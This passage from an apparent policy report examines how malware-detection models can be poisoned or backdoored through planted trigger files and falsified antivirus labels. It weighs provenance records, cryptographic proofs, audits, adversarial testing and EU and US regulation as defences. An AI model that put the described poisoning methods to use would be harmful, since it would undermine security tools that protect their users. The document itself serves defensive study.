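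Random repetition works best against repeated cheating. If it were the only check and covered 1% of steps, a trainer who cheated in one step would escape 99% of the time, while one who cheated in 300 would escape about 5% of the time. The fingerprints are meant to make brief cheating harder to hide. The fast version of the system also depends on the trainer being unable to imitate or alter a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own computer. This assumption is risky when the trainer is an antivirus company, because such companies employ people to take disguised programs apart.

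Zero-knowledge proofs let a vendor prove mathematically that a calculation was correct while keeping its inputs secret, so nobody has to trust such a program. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) presents the first such proof for XGBoost, which builds decision trees in much the same way as EMBER's standard model. With about 40,000 examples, 54 features and 100 trees, the proof took 53 minutes and required 154 gigabytes of traffic between the prover and the verifier.

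The number of examples had little effect on the time, but a dataset with 23 features took only 22 minutes, so the time seems to rise roughly in proportion to the number of features. If storage does too, EMBER's 2,351 features would need about 38 hours and nearly seven terabytes, before accounting for its 15 times as many examples. This might be acceptable for an annual audit, but not for every update.

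Training is harder to prove for neural networks. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image classifier. At that speed, 10,000 steps would take more than three months. The paper's own method tests the finished model instead of proving how it was trained. The vendor commits to the model, an auditor then chooses test examples, and the vendor proves how well the model did on them. Committing first stops the vendor from tuning the model to the test, but the proof gives no information about the training data and would miss a backdoor unless the test happened to include the trigger.

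A more basic limit of all proofs of training data is that they cannot detect poisoned files in the data a vendor declares. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) notes that work on such proofs generally assumes an authentic dataset, and it excludes forged data from the attacks it considers. A proof can catch a vendor that lies about its data, but if an outsider has planted files in data that the vendor honestly declares, the proof will confirm that the model learned from them.

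The same techniques could still help an auditor who isn't allowed to see a vendor's files. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a company commits to its dataset and model and later proves that its answers to an auditor's questions about them are correct. For example, an auditor might ask what share of the benign files came from the ten largest contributors.

### A record for each training file

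To answer such questions, the vendor needs a record for each file. The table shows what a useful record would contain, with an invented example for a harmless invoicing program that some engines wrongly flagged.

| Entry | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | A 256-bit fingerprint | Checking that the file has not changed |
| Submitter | Account 48213, through a purchased threat feed | Finding other files from the same source |
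| Time first seen | 3 March, 14:05 | Finding similar files that arrived together |
| Each engine's verdict and its date | 12 detections on 3 March, 1 on 20 April, with the engines named | Working out the label again if some engines were wrong |
| Label rule | Malicious at 10 or more detections, benign at 0 | Checking that the label follows from the verdicts |
| Label history | Malicious from 3 March, withdrawn on 20 April | Finding models that learned the old label |
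| Filters applied | Passed the near-duplicate check on 5 March | Finding out which filters missed a bad file |
| Training runs | The March and early April models | Deciding which models to replace |

The vendor has to start the record when the file arrives, because it may be impossible to find out months later what an engine reported at the time. Hershkovitz similarly recommends that government agencies require provenance controls when datasets and models are created, not only when the models are deployed.

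Storage is not a serious obstacle. If 70 engines each scan a file three times and each dated verdict takes 10 bytes, the file's verdicts take 2,100 bytes. With the other entries, a record might take 3 kilobytes, so the records for 100 million files would fill about 300 gigabytes, less than many laptops hold.

The vendor can also sign all the records at once. It hashes each record, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and a signature on the last hash covers every record. To prove that one record belongs to a set of 100 million, the vendor needs to reveal only that record and about 27 hashes.

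### Three kinds of bad data

Suppose someone alters the dataset after collection, for example by changing the numbers in 130 network records, the smallest dose in the Thales experiment. The hashes would no longer match the signed list, and the vendor could find the altered records before training. A copy from a website that imitates the real one would also fail this check, as long as the vendor knows whose signature to expect.

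This protection works only if the signature covers the labels as well as the files, because changing "malicious" to "benign" in a separate table leaves the file's hash untouched. Someone other than the signer must also keep a copy of the old signature. For example, the operators of China's vulnerability database could have signed their backdated entries, and the new signatures would have been valid, but Recorded Future's old screenshots would still have exposed the change.

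Suppose an attacker deceives the engines, as Bi-Iocane did, and a harmless program gets 26 detections. Its record would still be accurate, because the hash matches, the engines did return those verdicts, and the vendor applied its rule correctly. The file would enter training as malware, and no signature check could prevent it.

Because the record lists which engines detected a file, not just how many, the vendor can recount the detections if analysts learn that a group of engines share a bad signature. A file with 26 detections, 20 of them from that group, drops to 6 when the group is excluded and no longer counts as malicious under a threshold of 10. The vendor can run this check on its whole collection in one search, then look up which models were trained on the files whose labels changed.

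In the remaining case, an attacker submits 6,000 harmless programs that contain a trigger. Even their labels are correct, and they pass every check. An investigator who later reviewed their records one at a time would find no mistakes.

The vendor might discover the trigger months later, after malware carrying it gets past the detector. It could then search its collection for the same pattern. If the records show that most of the matching files arrived within a few weeks from a small group of accounts, the vendor would have reason to suspect other files from those accounts. The records would also show which versions of the detector were trained on the planted files. The vendor could retrain without those files and rescan any files the affected versions had marked as safe.

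The vendor can't do this search with hashes alone, because two files with the same trigger have unrelated hashes. It has to keep the files or at least their features. At 4 bytes per feature, storing EMBER's 2,351 features for 100 million files would take a little under a terabyte. If the trigger is in something the old features did not measure, the vendor needs the files themselves.

Hashes and signatures prevent tampering after collection, while the file's history mainly makes it easier to recover from poison that entered through normal collection. Recovery is important because most defenses that look for poison before training have done badly against newer attacks. But it begins only after someone notices a problem, and by then an attacker may have already used the backdoor.

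### Why a detector can't choose its authors

A malware detector has to be trained on files that its adversaries wrote, because those are the files it must recognize. Its developers therefore can't exclude all untrusted sources, as a software company can when it refuses code from people it doesn't trust.

General advice on AI supply chains can therefore go wrong in this field. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?* recommends SLSA-style controls for AI and automated filters that remove malicious or outlier data before training. Such filters make sense for a customer-service chatbot, but they could remove data that a malware classifier needs. In EMBER, malicious programs make up half of the labeled training data, and some of the most valuable new samples are outliers.

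Reviewing components also works better for software than for training data. A reviewer who reads code can hope to find its flaws, but even one who reviewed each training file perfectly would approve every harmless program that contains a trigger.

A defender of tracing can reply that malware authors control only part of what goes into a detector. They write the malicious files, but the vendor decides how to label them, which benign files to accept and who may handle the data. The vendor can require the labels, benign files and handlers to be trustworthy, much as a hospital laboratory keeps reliable records about dangerous samples.

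This is a strong reply, especially for benign files, which carried the trigger in most of the backdoor experiments. A vendor that accepted benign files only from known publishers, with valid signatures and build records, would shut out an anonymous attacker with 6,000 homemade programs. The vendor could still accept malware from anyone, and it could require more evidence for labels than the engines' verdicts.

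Unusual legitimate programs, such as those a company writes for its own staff or a hobbyist releases without a signature, would largely disappear from the benign half of the training data, and the detector would probably raise more false alarms on them. A vendor could compromise by accepting these files but giving them less weight, or by limiting how many may share a rare combination of features.

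Attackers can also work through trusted sources. A trigger planted by a software maker under government orders, or by a maintainer like Jia Tan, would come with excellent records. Strict rules for benign files would therefore stop most criminals but leave an opening for patient states, which have the most to gain from a lasting backdoor.

### What gets in the way in practice

The record is often weakest on who submitted the data. A vendor that buys a threat feed may learn only the feed's name. Requiring real identities on VirusTotal would deter worried office workers more than intelligence services, which can create false identities. SLSA deliberately allows pseudonyms, on the grounds that an account's history can matter more than a legal name. A stable pseudonym would be enough to group an account's uploads, but an attacker can also build up a history, as Jia Tan did over about two years.

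Because of copyright and licensing limits, an outside auditor may receive only the hashes of commercial programs. The auditor can then confirm that the list of files has not changed, but can't judge whether a label is right or look for a trigger.

Publishing the hashes would also let an attacker check which planted files had reached the training set. Attackers normally lack this feedback when poisoning a classifier. Vendors would do better to publish only the top hash of the Merkle tree and show individual records to auditors in confidence.

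Keeping every file and record can conflict with privacy. An uploaded file may contain a customer's name or an unreleased product, and the record may identify the person who sent it. If that person asks the vendor to delete the information, a permanent signed log makes deletion difficult. The vendor can reduce the conflict by storing names separately and putting only a random account number in the log. If it later deleted a name, it would lose some ability to trace the source but could still group the account's files.

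With millions of new files a day, vendors will also be tempted to replace the detailed history with a single trust score, but Montaruli warns that such scores are easy to manipulate. The thesis examines SourceRank, a score for open-source packages, on PyPI, the Python package repository. People use such scores, which are based on signs such as popularity and upkeep, to choose packages and sometimes to select training examples for detectors. A malicious package can still rank as trustworthy. An attacker who raises a package's score could get it into the benign half of a training set without evading any antivirus engine. A score may help a vendor decide which files to examine first, but it is poor evidence for a benign label.

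## Whether training-data audits should be required

Good records make a poisoned detector easier to investigate, but vendors mostly decide for themselves whether to keep them. As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union clearly requires companies that sell malware detectors to undergo training-data audits, in which someone able to report failures examines a model's data sources, labels, handling and tests. American agencies mostly offer advice, while the European Union has binding laws that have little to do with the training data of security products.

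### American advice and purchasing rules

The most detailed official advice is *AI Data Security* (2025), written by the NSA, CISA and FBI with partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It recommends keeping a signed record of where data came from and how it changed, checking hashes, and removing suspicious examples before every round of training. It also suggests that buyers require suppliers to certify that their datasets and models contain no known compromised data. CISA's accompanying alert, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), encouraged federal bodies, defense companies and infrastructure operators to review the advice but did not require them to follow it.

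Some of the advice suits security classifiers poorly. A malware detector can't learn only from authoritative sources, because criminals write much of what it needs to recognize. The agencies also suggest that a slow change in a model's performance is more likely to be ordinary drift, and an abrupt one more likely to be an attack. But the Boiling Frog attack on network monitoring worked because it was gradual, and a good backdoor hardly changes measured performance. Certification has a similar gap, because a vendor could truthfully certify a dataset containing 6,000 planted files if nobody had discovered them.

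The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend regular training-data audits to remedy statistical bias. For security, they advise a full audit of the database if it fails a certificate check before training. This would help against tampering but not against poisoned files that entered through normal collection. The agencies concede that nobody can yet prescribe precise methods for filtering web-scale data, and ask developers for evidence, such as test results, that their filters work. A vendor required to produce such results would reveal more about its defenses than one that only certified its data.

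The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes many of the technical standards that American agencies use, has concentrated on terminology and risk management. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks on AI. According to the OECD, it pairs each category with defenses and assesses their limits. NIST describes this guidance as voluntary. In December 2025, the institute also published a preliminary draft of a voluntary cybersecurity profile for AI, which covers securing AI systems, using AI for defense and resisting attacks that use AI. A malware classifier falls under the first two headings because it is used for defense and must itself be secured.

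Defense purchasing could impose firmer duties. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys and listed data poisoning among the supply-chain risks to address. The act does not order training-data audits and leaves the detailed requirements to the department. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also calls for robust, secure-by-design AI in national security. How such policies affect a vendor in practice depends on what its contract requires it to show.

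### Whether the EU's AI Act reaches antivirus products

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, explicitly mentions poisoning. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate their training data. The same article covers evasion. But it applies only to high-risk systems, which most antivirus products probably aren't.

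An AI system can become high-risk by serving as a safety component in critical infrastructure, which the law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists as digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Recital 55 of the Act's preamble excludes components used only for cybersecurity. The European Commission's draft guidelines take the same view, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by another law firm, McCann FitzGerald. The Commission gives the example of an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing center, which is high-risk because it directly protects the building and the people in it. A malware detector on the center's servers would not be high-risk.

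The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were open for comment in draft until 23 July 2026. Such guidelines do not bind the courts, but the draft and the preamble agree on this point.

An AI system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product that needs an outside assessment, such as a medical device. This rule could once have covered some security software. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reported on a Commission document that applied the high-risk rules to AI cybersecurity components in wireless devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, seems to narrow the rule. A product no longer qualifies if it needs an outside assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety. AI whose failure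 would endanger health or safety still counts as a safety component, so a detector built into an insulin pump might be high-risk, while the same model on an office laptop would not.

Even detectors that qualify as high-risk have more time to comply. The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk rules for critical infrastructure and similar uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the rules will now apply from 2 August 2028. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly. The amendment does not settle whether monthly retraining on new malware counts as a change in design, so it is unclear whether frequently retrained detectors would stay exempt.

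### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of software and connected devices, places antivirus software in class I of its "important" products and intrusion detection systems in the stricter class II. Manufacturers can assess their own class I products if they fully apply recognized European standards, but class II products generally need an outside assessment. Under the Act's original timetable, manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, and most other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

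The Act requires manufacturers to assess security risks, protect data from unauthorized changes and list at least the main software components of their products. It does not expressly require them to trace or audit training data. Its preamble mentions data poisoning, but in a passage about products that are also high-risk AI. An outside assessor could still ask an intrusion-detection vendor how it deals with poisoning, because poisoning is a foreseeable risk. How thoroughly the assessor looks into this will depend on the standards and the assessor.

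The two laws also overlap, which could weaken Article 15. Under the July amendment, a high-risk AI system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The few detectors that are high-risk may therefore satisfy the rule on poisoning through a general product assessment. This avoids duplicate work but will do little about poisoned training data unless the assessment covers it.

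### The case for requiring audits

The best economic argument for a mandate is that vendors share sources of labels. Hershkovitz calls this "one-to-many risk", because one corrupted source can affect many systems. In Kaspersky's 2010 experiment, its false detections of harmless files spread to as many as 14 other vendors. A company that pays to check labels also helps competitors that copy its verdicts, so it may spend too little. Suppose checking a batch of labels costs $1 million and would save each of ten vendors $300,000. The check is worth $3 million in total, but no vendor would pay for it alone.

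The best reply is that auditing all ten vendors would repeat much of the same work. It would be cheaper to audit the threat feed or scanning service once and let vendors rely on the result for the data they took from it. Vendors also told Reuters in 2015 that they had become more careful about copying. The argument therefore supports audits of shared sources more strongly than audits of every company that uses them.

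A mandate could also help buyers, who can't see poisoning in a finished product. A guide to Nigerian law on Mondaq, a site that publishes legal commentary, advises companies buying any kind of AI to examine the vendor's data sources and validation before signing a contract. A large bank might be able to insist on this, but a dentist's office buying antivirus software for six computers can't, so it would benefit from an audit that someone else required.

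But the vendor often can't find the poisoned data either, and an auditor working from the same files may do no better. Buyers can also learn something from independent tests of how well products detect malware. Those tests would reveal a generally poor detector but miss a backdoor that protects one state's malware, which is when a buyer would most want an audit.

The case for requiring audits is strongest for public agencies. Hershkovitz argues that governments should treat public datasets, shared collections of models and their own AI pipelines as part of the national security attack surface. If thousands of government computers run the same detector, a single backdoor in it could expose them all. A private customer that accepts this risk mostly endangers itself, but an agency may also endanger citizens' records or emergency services.

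Governments can require training-data audits in their contracts, without a law covering every vendor. Vendors that never sell to governments would then avoid the cost. Agencies can also use detectors trained on different data, so that one backdoor is less likely to defeat every layer. Small local governments have little bargaining power, so a shared national contract would work better for them than negotiating alone.

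### The case against

There has been little public debate about audits of security vendors in particular, so the objections mostly come from evidence and arguments about other questions. An obvious objection is that no public evidence confirms that a state has poisoned a security classifier in use. Attackers do evade detectors, so vendors might do more good by spending the audit money on preventing evasion.

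Investigators rarely look for poisoning and would have trouble recognizing it, as supporters of audits can point out. But the same argument would justify auditing almost anything that leaves no visible trace. It better supports cheap measures that would produce evidence, such as keeping records and reporting suspicious cases, than immediately requiring audits, which are the most expensive measure.

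A poisoned detector may also pass an audit because its paperwork is good. Hershkovitz notes that audits of models are costly and can miss small, well-placed distortions. Even in a technically ambitious audit, auditors might have no reliable system to certify. The JRC (2023), the European Commission's research service, concluded that some high-risk systems using emerging AI technologies might be unable to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement.

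The arithmetic of sampling shows how much depends on what the auditor is looking for. If a share p of the files has a fault and the auditor draws n files at random, the chance of finding at least one faulty file is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the vendor has failed to keep proper records for 2% of its files, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Finding false labels can take a much larger sample. Bi-Iocane, the attack on antivirus verdicts, used a false-label rate of 0.06% for each target. At that rate, a sample of 1,000 files has only a 45% chance of including a false label, and the auditor needs about 5,000 to reach 95%. Checking that many labels would take one analyst ten years at four hours per file.

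AI could make these audits much cheaper. Raff and colleagues cite 46 minutes per sample for AI agents, and at that rate 100 agents could examine 5,000 files in under two days. The agents would make mistakes, and because so few files are poisoned, most of the labels they disputed might be correct. An auditor can reduce the share of false alarms by concentrating on files whose labels changed abruptly or on which antivirus engines disagreed. Checking labels doesn't help with harmless, correctly labeled files that contain a trigger.

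The best reply to the objection that audits only produce paperwork is to make auditors test whether controls work, not just check that a policy exists. They could recalculate labels from old verdicts or trace a sample of benign files to their sources. These tests would miss many backdoor triggers, but they would expose a vendor that accepted thousands of unexplained files from one account.

The delay caused by audits is a more practical concern, because detectors depend heavily on recent data. If a vendor trains a new model every 30 days and releases it at once, the newest data in the model on a customer's computer is 15 days old on average. If an auditor takes ten days to approve each release, the average rises to 25 days, and customers have less protection against new malware.

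A regulator can avoid most of the delay by auditing the vendor's process once or twice a year while releases continue. Automatic checks can run before each release, and a fuller examination can follow. The vendor would have to accept that an auditor might find a problem in a model it had already shipped, but this is better than delaying every update to look for a rare attack.

Attackers could also learn from a public audit report which sources a vendor trusts and which filters it uses. Confidential audits carry a less obvious risk, because if one firm audits ten vendors and keeps copies of their records, a foreign intelligence service can try to steal all ten sets from the same place. Auditors could instead work on each vendor's premises and take away only their conclusions and a signed hash of the records they examined, which can be used later to check whether those records have changed.

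The cost would also fall unevenly. The European Parliament and Council cited a heavier than expected compliance burden as a reason for amending the AI Act, and let smaller companies submit simplified documentation. If an audit costs $300,000, a vendor with $1 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.03% of its revenue on the audit, while a vendor with $5 million would spend 6%, which might drive it out of the market. With fewer vendors, more customers would depend on the same detectors, so the rule could worsen the problem it was meant to solve.

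Exempting small vendors from audits would leave out some of the companies most exposed to false labels, those that build detectors mainly from other companies' verdicts. A better compromise would let small vendors rely on an audit of their data supplier while keeping simple records of their own. A small vendor that protects a power station might still deserve closer scrutiny than a large one that mostly protects home computers.

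### The Kaspersky ban as a precedent

The United States has already restricted antivirus products because a foreign state might influence them. Congress barred federal agencies from using Kaspersky products in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2018. In June 2024, the Commerce Department banned the company from selling antivirus software and other cybersecurity products in the United States. New sales had to end by 20 July and updates by 29 September.

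The department judged Kaspersky by what Russia could do with its products, not by how well they detected malware. It reasoned that Russia's government could direct the company, that the software had extensive access to customers' computers and data, and that Kaspersky could use updates to install malicious code or could withhold them. Kaspersky objected that the decision rested on the geopolitical climate and theoretical concerns instead of a thorough evaluation of its products. It had offered to let a trusted third party verify their security, but the department concluded that nothing short of a ban would be enough.

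A regulator can avoid the difficulty of proving poisoning by judging suppliers on their exposure, which depends on who owns the company, which government can give it orders, and who can change its updates. The regulator then does not have to find a trigger in millions of files or wait for an attack. This test costs relatively little, and it is hard to evade by hiding a backdoor well. But it can also penalize a company that has done nothing wrong, deprive customers of a good detector, and encourage other governments to ban foreign products for political or commercial reasons.

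The decision did not depend on an audit of Kaspersky's training data, so it did not establish whether anyone had poisoned the company's detectors or whether false labels from Kaspersky had reached other vendors. The ban also exempted Kaspersky's threat-intelligence products. The exemption makes sense because threat information does not give Kaspersky the control over a customer's computer that an antivirus program does. But a company that used the information to label its training data could still train its classifier on Kaspersky's mistakes, or on deliberate falsehoods if there were any.

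In 2019, one of the large accounting firms audited how Kaspersky developed and released its antivirus databases, and confirmed that the company had controls to protect them from unauthorized changes. This was useful evidence against tampering by an outsider or a lone employee. It could not resolve the department's question, because a government order might come through the company's authorized managers. The audit also would not have revealed a harmless file containing a trigger if an outsider had submitted it in the ordinary way.

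The ban is therefore a good precedent for excluding a supplier that a hostile state could control, but a poor one for dealing with poisoned public data. Russia's intelligence services can upload files to VirusTotal whether the vendor that trains on them is in Moscow or California, so an American company whose ownership raises no concerns could pass the exposure test and still have a poisoned detector.

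### Four possible requirements

To reduce this risk, a government could require vendors to keep internal records, admit auditors bound by confidentiality, have testers attack their finished detectors, or report suspected poisoning. The table gives a rough judgment of what each requirement would achieve.

| Requirement | What it would probably catch | What it would probably miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
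| Internal records | Later tampering, and other files from a source known to be bad | Poison that nobody is looking for, and records the vendor falsifies | Engineering work and some storage |
| Confidential third-party audits | Missing records, weak labeling rules and heavy reliance on a few contributors | Correctly labeled files with an unknown trigger | Expert time and access to secrets |
| Adversarial testing | Easy evasion, crude poisoning and some simple triggers | Complex triggers, and backdoors for malware the testers don't have | Skilled testers, who must return after retraining |
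| Duties to report | Attacks on several vendors, once one of them notices | Attacks that no vendor notices | Staff time, false alarms and legal risk |

Internal records should come first, because auditors need them, as do vendors warned about a suspicious file. A rule would need to specify how long vendors must keep them. Jia Tan spent more than two years working toward the XZ Utils backdoor, so a one-year limit would be too short for the patient attackers who cause the most concern. A regulator could also require each vendor to regularly deposit a signed hash of its records with an outside body, to prevent the vendor from altering them before an inspection.

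A confidential audit brings in someone with less reason than the vendor to overlook a problem. That advantage shrinks if the vendor chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again. A regulator could assign auditors and protect them if they report a failure that the vendor disputes. It should also tell them which questions to answer. If auditors asked only whether the company has a data policy, almost any vendor would get a reassuring report. They would need actual figures to answer a question about its largest data contributors.

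Adversarial testing has the advantage of measuring the product itself. Skylight found that text from a game could get most malware past Cylance's detector, a weakness that an audit of labels might not have revealed. Testers don't need to see the training data, but their results show how to evade the product and need protection until the vendor has fixed the weakness.

Testers could also examine how files enter the training set. The vendor would run a separate copy of its collection and training system, and the testers would send it harmless files with a trigger that only they knew. They could then measure how many files were added to the training set and whether the resulting model learned the trigger. Using a copy would avoid contaminating the real detector or the public services that other vendors use. This would be much more expensive than an ordinary product test, so it makes most sense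 for large vendors and products that protect sensitive agencies.

Reporting is the measure with the clearest existing legal basis. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. This requirement would probably cover a backdoor that attackers were using to get malware past a detector, but probably not a suspicious batch of files that the vendor removed before training, even though a less careful competitor may have trained on the same batch.

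A broader reporting duty could cover that case if reports stayed confidential and the threshold was sensible. Vendors receive so many strange files that reporting all of them would bury the important ones. They might report only signs of coordination, such as thousands of unusual files that share a rare feature and come from new accounts. Other vendors could then search their own collections for the same feature. Regulators should not punish a company merely for reporting, because that would reward the companies that look least carefully.

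Requiring basic records and confidential reports from most vendors therefore seems justified even with so few confirmed incidents. Full audits and adversarial tests are easier to justify for widely shared data sources and for detectors that protect important public systems, where one mistake could spread far. Extending them to the whole industry would make more sense if the reports showed that attackers were regularly poisoning training data, or if auditors became much better at detecting poisoned data.
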